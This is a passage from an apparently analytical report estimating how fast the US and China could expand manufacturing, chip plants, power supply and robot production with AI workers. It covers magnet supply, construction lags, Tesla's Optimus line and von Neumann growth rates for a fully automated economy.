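The strongest magnets contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and often a little dysprosium or terbium, which keeps them magnetic when the motor gets hot. Rare earths aren't especially rare in the ground, but separating them from each other and turning them into magnets is difficult, and China does most of both. Designers can use weaker magnets, or motors without any, but those motors are heavier for the same force, which is a serious drawback in a robot arm that has to lift its own weight.

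In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers outside China soon ran short, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week. Elon Musk told investors that the controls had affected Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. China announced much broader controls in October but suspended them in November after talks with the United States. The rules change often, so an analyst should check which ones apply on the date of the estimate.

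Humanoids would need far less than 90% of the world's magnets. If each takes 3 kilograms and the world makes 200,000 tonnes a year, which is probably a low estimate, a million humanoids would use 1.5% of a year's supply. The United States has 3% of capacity, or 6,000 tonnes a year, which is enough for two million humanoids if nobody else bought any. But American makers of cars, drones, wind turbines and factory motors need magnets too, and they would have lost their Chinese supply at the same time. The right test is therefore how many magnets all American industry needs and how many of those it could replace within a year.

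### American strengths

The largest American advantage is the sevenfold lead in AI computing power. American companies design most of the chips, but TSMC makes the majority of the most advanced ones in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The advantage therefore depends on allies as much as on the United States itself, and a blockade of Taiwan would threaten access to the factories.

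The United States leads China in aerospace, which counts of robots and steel don't reflect. Boeing delivered about 600 airliners in 2025, while the Chinese planemaker COMAC delivered about 15 of its C919. The C919's engines come from a joint venture between GE Aerospace, an American company, and Safran of France. The United States held up exports of engine technology to COMAC for several weeks in 2025, during the same dispute in which China restricted magnet exports. Each country had something the other couldn't quickly replace. Aerospace also develops skills used to make other machines, including precision casting and the machining of hard alloys.

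American companies can also raise very large sums for uncertain projects. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, the four biggest spenders on data centers, invested roughly $400 billion in 2025. If investors became convinced that robots could do most manual work, American firms could probably fund new factories on a similar scale. This advantage is limited to risky investment. China invests somewhat more overall in dollars, despite its smaller economy, because it invests about 40% of its GDP and the United States a little over 20%. Money alone won't shorten the wait for a gear grinder when every maker has a backlog, though a rich buyer may be able to move up the queue.

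### Counting allies

Many comparisons set China against the United States alone. This makes sense for assessing American factories, but an estimate of what the United States could obtain should also include Japan, Germany and South Korea, which make many of the robots, machine tools and ships that the United States lacks. Some analysts are inconsistent, crediting the United States with Taiwanese chips but not with Japanese machine tools. A comparison should use the same rule for every product when deciding which countries' output to count.

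| Measure | Group compared with China | Group | China | China ÷ group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot installations, 2025 | US, Japan, South Korea, Germany | about 130,000 | 354,000 | 2.7 |
| Share of robot stock, 2024 | US, Japan, South Korea, Germany | 32.5% | 43.5% | 1.3 |
| Share of manufacturing value added | US, eurozone, Japan | about 37% | about 28% | 0.8 |
| Share of advanced-industry output, 2022 | OECD countries | 58% | nearly 25% | 0.4 |

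The share held by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had fallen from 64% in 2012, by ITIF's figures. The OECD doesn't include Taiwan, so the last row somewhat understates what American partners can make. Adding allies greatly changes the comparison in shipbuilding, because South Korea and Japan together build about 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, but it changes little in magnets, where Japan adds only 3%.

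Adding allies' capacity to America's assumes that the United States could use all of it, but allies have their own customers. Japanese firms sell controls and robots to China, and German carmakers run factories there. Allies might stay neutral in a trade dispute, and some of their plants could come under attack in a war. Counting a fraction of their capacity is more realistic. If half of the robots that Japan, South Korea and Germany install each year served American needs, China's installations would be 4.2 times America's, compared with 9.2 times for the United States alone and 2.7 times if all the allies' installations counted. China has partners as well, and a full comparison should also count a fraction of Russia's metals and energy.

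### Choosing a ratio

In the table, a ratio above 1 means that China has more. Averaging the ratios into a single index would be a mistake, because the result would depend mostly on which rows were included. Shipbuilding alone would dominate the average. Value added corrected for prices, at about 2.4 to 1, is a reasonable starting point for the physical input P in the ceiling formula, with the gross output ratio of 2.9 as a higher case. The other ratios help with narrower questions, such as which industry would run short first.

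| Measure | China ÷ US | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, market prices | 1.6 | Comparing income from manufacturing |
| Manufacturing value added, if Chinese prices are 30% lower | about 2.4 | A first estimate of total physical production |
| Gross manufacturing output, 2020 | 2.9 | The flow of goods that AI workers could help manage |
| Robot stock, 2024 | 5.1 | Robot arms available now |
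| Robot installations, 2025 | 9.2 | The current pace of buying robots, replacements included |
| Robots per manufacturing employee, 2024 | 0.5 | How automated the average factory job is |
| Manufacturing workers, 2024 | 9.5 | People in factories whom AI workers could guide |
| Machine tool production | roughly 3 to 4 | Ability to equip new factories without imports |
| Crude steel, 2025 | about 12 | Heavy construction, ships and large machinery |
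| Merchant shipbuilding | several hundred | Shipyards only |
| Electricity generation, 2024 | 2.3 | Power for factories and data centers together |
| Magnet capacity | 30 | American exposure to an export ban |
| AI computing power added since 2022 | 0.14 | How many AI workers each country can run |

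## Estimating how long new factories, power supply and chip plants take

The figures for the United States and China describe what each country can make now. To make much more, a country has to build new plants. The construction lag is the time between committing resources to new capital and getting output from it. A car factory in China can take about a year, a precision-parts plant in the West about three years, and a chip plant or a large grid connection four years or more. AI workers might cut the time for a parts plant by a quarter to a third, but they can't do much to shorten queues for equipment.

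### Finding the longest chain of steps

A new factory needs permits, a prepared site, a building, power and machines. Workers then install the machines and qualify the process, which means making trial products and proving that they meet the specification. After that, output rises to its full rate over several months as staff learn the work and fix faults.

Some of these steps can overlap, such as waiting for machine tools to arrive while the building goes up, so adding up all the durations overestimates the total time. The analyst instead lists how long each step takes and which steps must finish before it can start. The opening date depends on the longest chain of dependent steps, which project planners call the critical path. Only time saved on this path brings the opening forward, and a week saved there brings it forward by a full week unless another chain becomes the longest.

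The table applies this to an imaginary American plant that makes reducers for robot joints. The durations are invented, though the times for machine delivery and qualification roughly fit the order backlogs and wear tests described earlier.

| Step | Can start after | Months today | Months with AI workers | What AI workers can't speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant design | – | 3 | 1 | The owners' decisions |
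| Permits | Design | 6 | 4 | Public hearings and comment periods |
| Site preparation | Permits | 3 | 3 | Digging and drainage |
| Structure | Site preparation | 8 | 7 | Erecting steel, curing concrete |
| Power connection | Design | 14 | 14 | The utility's queue and its equipment orders |
| Machine tool delivery | Design | 12 | 12 | The makers' backlog |
| Installation | Structure, power and machine tools | 3 | 2 | Moving and leveling heavy machines |
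| Qualification | Installation | 9 | 7 | Running gearboxes until they wear |
| Climb to full output | Qualification | 6 | 3 | Practice on the machines |

With today's methods, the structure is ready after 20 months, the power after 17 and the machine tools after 15. Installation therefore starts in month 20. The plant can sell its first gearboxes after 32 months and reaches full output after 38.

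With AI workers, the plant reaches full output in month 27, 11 months sooner. Five of those months are saved after the machines are in place, when AI workers can pick the most informative tests and trace faults quickly. The structure and the power connection now both finish in month 15. If crews worked around the clock to put up the structure in four months instead of seven, the plant would open no sooner, because it would still have no power until month 15.

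If the firm bought an empty factory with a good power supply, it would not have to wait for a site, a building or a power connection. But the machine tools would still arrive in month 13, so full output would come in month 25, only two months earlier than with a new building. To save more time, the firm would have to reserve machine tools before finishing the design, or find used ones.

Real projects usually run later than this kind of calculation suggests, because a step that depends on several others has to wait for the slowest. If the structure, the power and the machines each have an 80% chance of being on time, and the delays are unrelated, the chance that all three are on time is only 51%.

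### Building and converting factories

Tesla's Shanghai factory is the usual example of a fast build. Construction took 168 days, and Epoch AI estimates that the factory made trial cars eight months after Tesla broke ground in January 2019. Epoch AI also estimates that building a factory in China takes six to nine months when cost is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more typical.

Tesla had signed its agreement with the city in July 2018, so the time from commitment to trial cars was closer to 14 months. Tesla also had a working process to copy, because it already made the same car in California. A company building a new kind of robot has no such process and will probably spend much longer on qualification.

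Outside China, a comparable new plant typically takes two years or more, according to Epoch AI. That fits the average of 25.6 months that Körding and Marinescu cite for large American manufacturing projects.

Converting an existing car plant is faster, at 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI cites Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, where switching 3 million square feet from gasoline to electric vehicles takes 8 to 10 months. That appears to be the planned length of the shutdown, since Ford stopped making gasoline cars there only in December 2025, four months before Epoch AI published the figure. Ford announced the project in August 2025 and scheduled the first electric trucks for 2027, so the first truck is due at least 16 months after the announcement.

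Conversion saves the most time where permits and construction are slow. Epoch AI sees less advantage in conversion in China, where a new plant can be ready in six to nine months.

A forecast for a whole industry also has to account for building many plants at once. Agility Robotics designed its 70,000-square-foot factory to make 10,000 humanoids a year, but Epoch AI puts its current output at 150 to 500 a year. If such factories reached 60% of their designed output, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, which Epoch AI compares to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It estimates that building them would take about 40,000 construction workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000 people, who could train during construction. At Agility's current output per square foot, the same production would need at least 12 times as much space.

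### Tesla's Optimus line

Tesla's plan to build its Optimus robot in Fremont, California, is the best-documented attempt to convert a car plant to making robots. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Tesla would stop making its Model S and Model X cars and turn their Fremont production line into a robot factory. Tesla was still installing the robot line in July, Interesting Engineering reports. Musk called Optimus the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to make in volume and said there was "no existing supply chain" for it.

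On October 21, Tesla reported that production of its Optimus robot had started. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, adds that most of the line, designed for a million robots a year, was in place. Musk said reaching that rate would take at least another year because parts of the design were still changing. His goal is the end of 2027, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tesla lance la production du robot Optimus* (2026).

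| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Decision to convert the Fremont line |
| July 2026 | Installation under way, no confirmed robots from the line |
| October 2026 | Production started, no output figure |
| End of 2026 | About 1,000 a week, if recent growth continues |
| End of 2027 | Goal of 20,000 a week, first deliveries to other companies |

The conversion took about nine months, within the normal range for a car plant. Reaching full output would take at least 14 more months, even if Tesla meets its goal, so counting only the conversion would leave out more than half of the lag.

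Tesla hasn't published how many robots the line has made. Its October report left the entry for Optimus capacity blank, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. The figure of 1,000 a week comes from another article, which Le Fil Robotique summarizes. In that article, Tesla said its production rate had risen tenfold since the second quarter, but the starting rate was probably very low because the new line had no confirmed output in that quarter.

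Raising Optimus production from 1,000 a week to 20,000 in a year would require it to double every 2.8 months. World shipments of humanoids have been doubling every six to eight months, and at that pace Tesla would reach 20,000 a week during 2029. A single factory can grow faster than an industry. In the first half of 2018, Tesla raised output of its Model 3 car from about 800 a week to 5,000, doubling every two and a quarter months, although it got there six months late. With Optimus, a much less familiar product, Tesla would have to keep up almost that pace for twice as long.

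The number of parts is one reason to expect production to grow more slowly. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, according to 易, and Musk expects the weakest part of the supply chain to determine how fast production grows. If each part had a 99.99% chance of being available in a given week, and shortages were unrelated, all 10,000 would be available in only 37% of weeks. Even with the simpler parts list that Epoch AI uses, making a million humanoids a year would take twice as many planetary reducers as the world now makes.

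The design isn't settled either. Lambert reports that one of Tesla's engineers listed the hand among the hardest pieces of hardware, along with custom gears that may not be reliable enough. Musk wants to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. AI workers can propose better gears within hours, but Tesla still has to make them and run them for months. A late change to the hand could also force Tesla to replace tooling it has already installed.

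Many of the first robots will practice tasks to produce training data rather than do useful work in factories. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for this purpose, which would take 10 to 20 weeks at 1,000 a week.

If production reaches 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 and then doubles every six to eight months, Tesla will build roughly 90,000 to 110,000 robots in 2027. Steady growth to 20,000 a week would give about 330,000. The lower range is already more than twice what all makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026, so it is better used as a high estimate than a central one. Musk's earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. According to Interesting Engineering, he had predicted that thousands of Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's own factories by the end of 2025.

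### Chip plants

Chip plants are among the slowest factories to build. Taiwan's TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, began construction in spring 2021, moved in the first machines in December 2022 and started volume production in late 2024. The whole process took about four and a half years. Going from the first machines to volume production took about two years, longer than getting the building ready for the machines.

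TSMC had planned to start production in Arizona in 2024. During installation, it postponed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers with the right skills, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Production started slightly ahead of the revised date. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months from the start of construction to volume production, compared with about 43 in Arizona. The Japanese plant makes older kinds of chips, so faster building doesn't explain the whole difference.

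AI workers could probably help most with qualification, when engineers adjust hundreds of process steps until enough of the chips work. But a wafer, the silicon disc on which a plant makes chips, takes around three months to go through all the steps. Each complete trial therefore takes that long however quickly engineers analyze the results, although they can test single steps faster.

If a plant approved in December 2026 took as long as the Japanese plant did from its announcement, it would start volume production in about 2030. On the Arizona plant's timetable, it would start in 2031. Until then, the number of AI workers depends on existing plants and those under construction, and on how much of their capacity goes to AI chips instead of chips for phones and cars. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency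 expects that shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

### Data centers and their power supply

Data centers can go up faster than the power supply they need. In 2024 Musk's company xAI fitted out a former appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, using gas turbines on site because the grid connection was too small. A new data center more often takes two to three years. The IEA tracked AI data centers by satellite and found that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, which means it doubled in less than a year.

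Power equipment takes longer. The figures for transformers and power lines below are the agency's estimates from 2025, so current waits may be longer.

| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| New data center | 2 to 3 years |
| Large transformer | up to 4 years |
| Large gas turbine | about 3 to 5 years |
| New high-voltage line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years |
| Advanced chip plant in the US | about 4.5 years |

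Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that they will use about 1,000 a year by 2030 under current policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites have a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts and that power grids are a tighter limit than chips.

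That is about as much power as Britain uses at its peak, according to Jiemian News (2026). In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centers would need more power than all customers there now use at peak. If all 93 AI sites ran at full capacity all year, they would use 438 terawatt-hours, or 85% of the projected increase for all data centers. The projection therefore leaves little room for other new data centers unless many of the 93 open late, run well below capacity or never get built.

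More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to agency figures reported by Enlit, an energy trade publisher. The total is a poor measure of future demand, because it includes solar farms and batteries as well as data centers, and developers often apply in several places for one project. But the applications still take up grid engineers' time, and IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) describes how the rush of projects is delaying connections and approvals. AI workers could help by running the studies that show whether a grid can carry a new load.

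Some American developers avoid the queue by generating their own power from gas. The IEA found that about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building. To supply a data center reliably, a project needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses. Turbine orders jumped 70% in 2025. If makers had been keeping up with orders until then and couldn't produce more, that year's orders would add more than eight months to the wait. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is faster for large numbers of data centers, and expects it to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

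A data center could also get connected sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain, an arrangement the IEA wants grid operators to explore. This could work for AI workers running long research jobs, which could stop for an hour, but not for those answering customers.

Power shortages will probably slow the growth in the number of AI workers without stopping it. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers, which rose 50% in 2025, to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year. Assuming newer chips get 40% more computing from each unit of electricity every year, total computing power would grow 75% a year and double every 15 months. That is slower than in 2025, when it was doubling every eight months, but still far faster than the growth of machines and buildings.

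### Why the effective lag is about half the construction time

A firm pays for a factory as it is built, so the effective lag is the average time between spending the money and the building opening. With even spending, this is half the construction time. For example, if a firm spends $1 million a month for 24 months, the first million is tied up for 24 months before the building opens and the last for hardly any time, so the average is 12 months.

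The rule applies only while the firm is spending. During qualification, all the money is already tied up, so those months count in full. If output then rises steadily from zero to full capacity, the plant loses half of what it could have produced in that time, so half of those months count.

For the reducer plant with today's methods, construction and installation take 23 months, which gives an effective lag of 11.5 months if spending is even. Qualification adds nine months and the climb adds three, bringing the effective lag to 23.5 months. Applying the half rule to the whole 38 months would give 19, which is too low because it also halves the qualification time. With AI workers, the total effective lag is 17 months.

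Firms rarely spend evenly during construction. If machine tools make up half the cost and the firm pays for them on delivery in month 20, the construction part falls from 11.5 months to about seven. But until then the machine tool makers have their own money tied up in steel and half-finished machines, so an estimate for the whole economy has to include that wait too.

The effective lag measures how much delays slow an economy that reinvests its output, not when a plant will open. A robot maker that needs gearboxes from the new plant would still wait 32 months for the first ones, or 24 with the help of AI workers.

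## Estimating how fast an automated economy could expand its own capital

The limits so far assume that people still do most of the physical work. This section considers an economy in which robots and AI systems can do every job in the mines, power plants and factories that an industrial economy needs, including the factories that make robots. Calculations from American industrial data suggest that such an economy could at best double about every one to two years. The present economy makes too few machines to start at that pace, so its first doubling would take roughly four to five years on favorable assumptions.

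Nobody knows when robots will be able to do all this work. These estimates describe what could follow full automation, so an analyst has to guess separately when that will happen.

### Three stages of industrial growth

Forethought expects industry to pass through three stages after AI masters cognitive work. First, AI directs human manual workers, which raises output only once because the number of workers is limited. Next, robots take over the physical work, and growth compounds because factories can make everything they contain, including the robots. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which molecular-scale machines might copy themselves faster because small things take less time to build.

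In the second stage, the network of plants reproduces as a whole, so no single robot has to copy itself. One plant makes the arm, another the gearbox and a third the steel. How fast the network reproduces therefore depends on how much output it gets from all its capital, including power plants and buildings.

### Two short estimates

One of Forethought's estimates divides the value of manufacturing's physical capital by the value manufacturing adds in a year. In 2022, American manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value (Forethought's text mistakenly gives both figures in billions). If all that added value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing would produce the equivalent of its own capital in about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6).

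Simple division leaves out compounding. New factories would start producing before the two years are over, so with continuous reinvestment the capital would grow 48% a year and double in 1.4 years. If 7.5% of it wore out each year, it would grow 41% a year and double in 1.7 years.

Forethought then adjusts its two-year figure by judgment. Labor makes up roughly half of production costs and robots wouldn't be free, but Forethought expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh that. After including the two- to fourfold gain from AI direction, it estimates about a year or less.

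The $5.4 trillion leaves out the mines, railways and power plants that supply the factories. Manufacturers pay those suppliers for today's deliveries, but twice as many factories would need about twice as many mines and power plants. A power plant also needs much more capital per dollar of yearly output than a typical factory. Before the adjustment for AI direction, the estimate therefore probably overstates how fast the economy could expand its capital.

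The other estimate is of how soon a robot could earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much work, and Forethought doubles that to account for skillful direction by AI, which makes the robot's work worth $240,000 a year. A robot that costs $100,000 would then pay for itself in five months.

Robot makers can't expand that fast at today's prices, because they spread the cost of a factory over many years. If a maker normally spreads it over ten years but the number of robots has to double every year, the price of each robot must cover about ten times as much of the factory's cost. Building the factory in weeks would raise the cost further. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then halves it because AI workers would replace the people now paid to design robots and manage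 their production.

Forethought trusts this estimate less than the first, and equal weight would be hard to justify. The $40,000 is what manual labor earns while manual workers are scarce. As robots multiplied, that wage would fall and the payback time would lengthen, so the estimate describes the profit on the first robots better than the growth of a robot economy.

Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong. But they drew materials and workers from a much larger economy, which a whole economy can't do. Forethought's summary gives about a year for the first robot doublings, but its appendix ends with "a few years", which fits this record better.

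### An economy with two industries

Counting suppliers properly requires an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

An invented economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One makes materials, the other makes machines, and both need machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

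| | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Output in a year | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Materials used in a year | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Machines in place | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Machines that wear out in a year | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The two industries use exactly the $50 billion of materials that the economy makes. Of the $100 billion of new machines, $20 billion replace worn-out ones and $80 billion add to the stock of $200 billion. The economy therefore grows 40% a year and doubles in 1.7 years. A different mix would grow more slowly, because either materials would pile up or machines would stand idle for lack of materials.

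This 40% is the maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest that capital can grow if the economy reinvests all its output. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it. For any number of industries, the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output, and A gives the inputs used up per dollar of output. B gives the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, D gives the part of that capital that wears out each year, and g is the growth rate. Under the equation, output must cover inputs, replacements and new capital. Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow together at the maximum rate.

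### The calculation for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to 398 American industries, using tables for 2017, the latest available at that level of detail. It assumes that robots and AI replace all workers and that production methods otherwise stay the same. The table shows the annual growth rate as the calculation adds each cost, for three of the working patterns described earlier.

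| Costs included | Current hours | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labor is free) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining needs twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with all costs | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

These are continuous rates, so an economy growing at 0.59 a year is about 80% larger after twelve months. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. The calculation assumes that machines wear out with age, not use. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points in the emergency case and 9 points at 168 hours a week.

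Other rich countries' tables give similar results. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects a somewhat higher rate there, because Chinese production uses more labor.

**Robots.** The central case assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of a person paid $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year. Its work is worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Making robots takes up 1.4% of the fast-growing economy's output, so their cost barely changes the result. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, before accounting for mining costs and lags.

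A robot's performance matters as much as its price. A robot working 8,760 hours a year would match the hours of more than four full-time jobs, whereas the "useful robot" in the earlier conversion table does about half of one job. At the roughly $114,000 that UBTech earned per humanoid in 2025, a useful robot's work would cost about 35 times Binder's central figure. Extrapolating Binder's results to that cost gives growth of about 0.2 a year, or a doubling time of a little over three years.

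A robot must also last long enough to repay its cost. Even the robot in the central case would earn only about $22,000 in a month, so if it wore out by then, its earnings would fall short of its $30,000 price.

Miners dig the best deposits first, so a growing economy needs more equipment for each ton of metal. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per ton over the first several doublings, and iron mines about 1.5 times. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

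Oil is a bigger problem because producers have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building four times today's capital would use up most of the rest. An economy that switched entirely to electricity would grow at 0.45 a year with solar panels and four-hour batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power, before accounting for lags. The solar figure is too high because four hours of storage doesn't last a night.

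The 0.59 figure therefore fits an economy that still burns a lot of fossil fuel. Binder says that without fossil fuel, doubling times would be closer to two years than one.

Construction lags slow growth more when an economy could otherwise grow faster. Suppose each dollar of capital could produce 80 cents of new capital a year. Without a lag, capital would grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. With a two-year lag, the capital that comes into use today was started two years ago, when the economy was smaller. The growth rate g then satisfies g = 0.8 × e^(−2g), which gives 0.38. Doubling the capital's productivity would raise growth only to 0.54, compared with 1.6 without a lag.

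Binder's main result assumes average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. The imaginary reducer plant described earlier had an effective lag of 17 months even with AI workers, mostly because of construction and testing. In Binder's calculation, lengthening the lags to two years for structures and six months for equipment reduces the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. With a solar-powered grid as well, the rate would be roughly 0.3 a year, a doubling time of a little over two years.

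### Why today's economy would start slowly

The American economy has the wrong mix of industries for this kind of growth. Machinery makes up 1.1% of its output, compared with 17.1% in the fastest-growing economy. Primary metals make up 0.6%, compared with 6.7%, and construction makes up 4.7%, compared with 19.5%.

The two-industry economy takes longer to double for the first time if most of its machines start out making consumer goods. Suppose $140 billion of its $200 billion of machines do so. The remaining $60 billion, split evenly between making materials and making machines, produce $30 billion of new machines a year. Replacements take $20 billion of that, so the whole stock grows only 5% in the first year.

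If all additional machines go to the materials and machine industries, the total doubles after 5.5 years, again 2.6 years later and a third time 2.1 years after that. The doubling time approaches the 1.7 years of the ideal mix.

Binder modeled this transition for the United States with 71 industries, keeping consumption at or above today's level and directing investment toward the fast-growing mix. Energy output is a useful gauge of the whole economy because every industry needs energy and power plants take a lot of capital to expand. The results below assume emergency working hours.

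| Share of GDP invested | Average lag | First doubling of energy output | Further time to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | over 3.3 years |

Under the most plausible combinations, the first doubling takes four to five years and the second about half as long. Investing more than about 70% of GDP doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse saves at most a few months, since most of them are either already needed or, like houses, of little use to a factory.

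These times are probably somewhat too short. In the model, machinery output doubles within months, whereas the world's machine tool output took two years to rise 67% after the slump of 2009. The model also assumes mature automation from the start and a planner who makes no mistakes. But firms may build many robots and machine tools before full automation arrives, which would give the economy a better starting mix of capital.

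Binder's model has more than 20 million robots in use after about four years. Epoch AI's forecasts for a surge in demand, extended by a year, give between 8 million and 28 million, so that figure is possible but toward the high end.

### Whether growth would speed up

Binder's main calculation uses the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when labor was expensive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that redesigning production with known methods could raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, which would double output every four to eight months.

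The best-supported change is to stop building offices, driver's cabs and other things that only human workers need. With construction times cut to the fastest on record, that raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Firms could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all its life, so most of its durability is wasted.

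Older production methods could also speed up growth. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people but used less equipment per ton of steel, which is an advantage when robots can replace those workers cheaply. If labor is treated as free, the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. But modern factories can't simply adopt old methods for every product, and this part of the calculation doesn't repeat the adjustments for scarce resources, so its range is better treated as a high estimate.

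Growth could speed up further as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Forethought expects the cost of making a robot to halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, and each halving would double the robots' growth rate. It bases this range on other industries because it found no trustworthy data for robots. If the first doubling took a year and costs halved every three doublings, the number of robots would become infinite in less than five years. That is impossible, so the pattern must stop at some point.

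Energy sets one physical limit on growth. A solar panel has to run for some time before it has produced as much energy as was used to make it, and the growth rate can't exceed one divided by that payback time in years. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, in its fourth part, puts the payback time for today's solar power industry at about 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year.

Thin solar panels designed to last one year might take about ten days to generate the energy needed to build them, their storage and 1,000 kilometers of power lines. After allowing for the factories and their delays, the power system could double in about 16 days at best. The design depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and robots or chips might take much longer to reproduce.

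Forethought reaches a similar figure from biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Animals don't produce industrial capital such as power plants when they reproduce, so their doubling times are weak evidence of how fast an industrial economy could grow.

Research could also make growth accelerate. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that in standard growth models, a larger economy produces more ideas, and those ideas raise the output of everything else. Full automation would let labor, capital and ideas grow together. Epoch AI cautions that other bottlenecks may also hold back growth today.

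### How much people would reinvest

The fastest rates assume that nobody consumes any of the additional output. Economists often estimate a more realistic rate with the Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later:

growth = (maximum rate − discount rate) ÷ η

The discount rate measures how much less people value the future than the present, and η measures how quickly additional consumption loses value as people get richer. Binder's figures fit a discount rate of 10% and an η of 1.5. These values reduce growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year in the emergency case, giving a doubling time of 2.2 years, and from 0.95 to 0.57 a year at 168 hours a week.

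Consuming as much of output as people do today would slow growth much more. In reply to a reader, Forethought noted that people consume about 80% of output, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued. Even this estimate is too optimistic, because the remaining 20% also has to replace worn-out capital. With a maximum growth rate of 0.59 and 7.5% of capital wearing out each year, investing a fifth of output gives growth of about 6% a year and a doubling time of 12 years.

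Binder expects competition to keep investment high. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. This argument applies well to rival armies or companies, but less well to voters who want higher living standards now.

People might also stop wanting more physical goods. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* argues that richer consumers spend more on light, valuable products such as medical devices, which depend more on research and design than on the amount of steel used. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double three or four times, so weak demand is more likely to end rapid growth than to prevent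 it from starting.

### What would delay growth

Chips are the most serious potential cause of delay. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that ASML can make only about 65 of its most advanced chip-printing machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. Its suppliers also have limited capacity. The paper assumes humanoid robots aren't available, so its argument applies to the years before full automation.

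In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that a shortage of skilled people will limit chipmaking over the next decade, though they still consider a significant expansion plausible. Full automation would remove that shortage.

Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that chips make up a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can compensate for long lead times. Binder had not studied the question in detail and acknowledged that a chip shortage might not show up in the model because it groups chips into a broader industry.

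The reply also depends on how much computing an AI worker needs. Binder assumes that one server, costing $425,000 with its share of the data center, can replace more than a hundred workers. This assumption rests on an estimate of the brain's computing power, for which the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. Binder agrees that if AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing, the cost could greatly slow growth, at least until computing became cheaper.

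Mines take even longer than chip plants. A reader of Forethought's post cited averages of more than ten years to explore a deposit and establish that it is worth mining, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. Forethought answered that an economy doubling every year could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. That works for deposits already explored, but it doesn't shorten the search for new ones.

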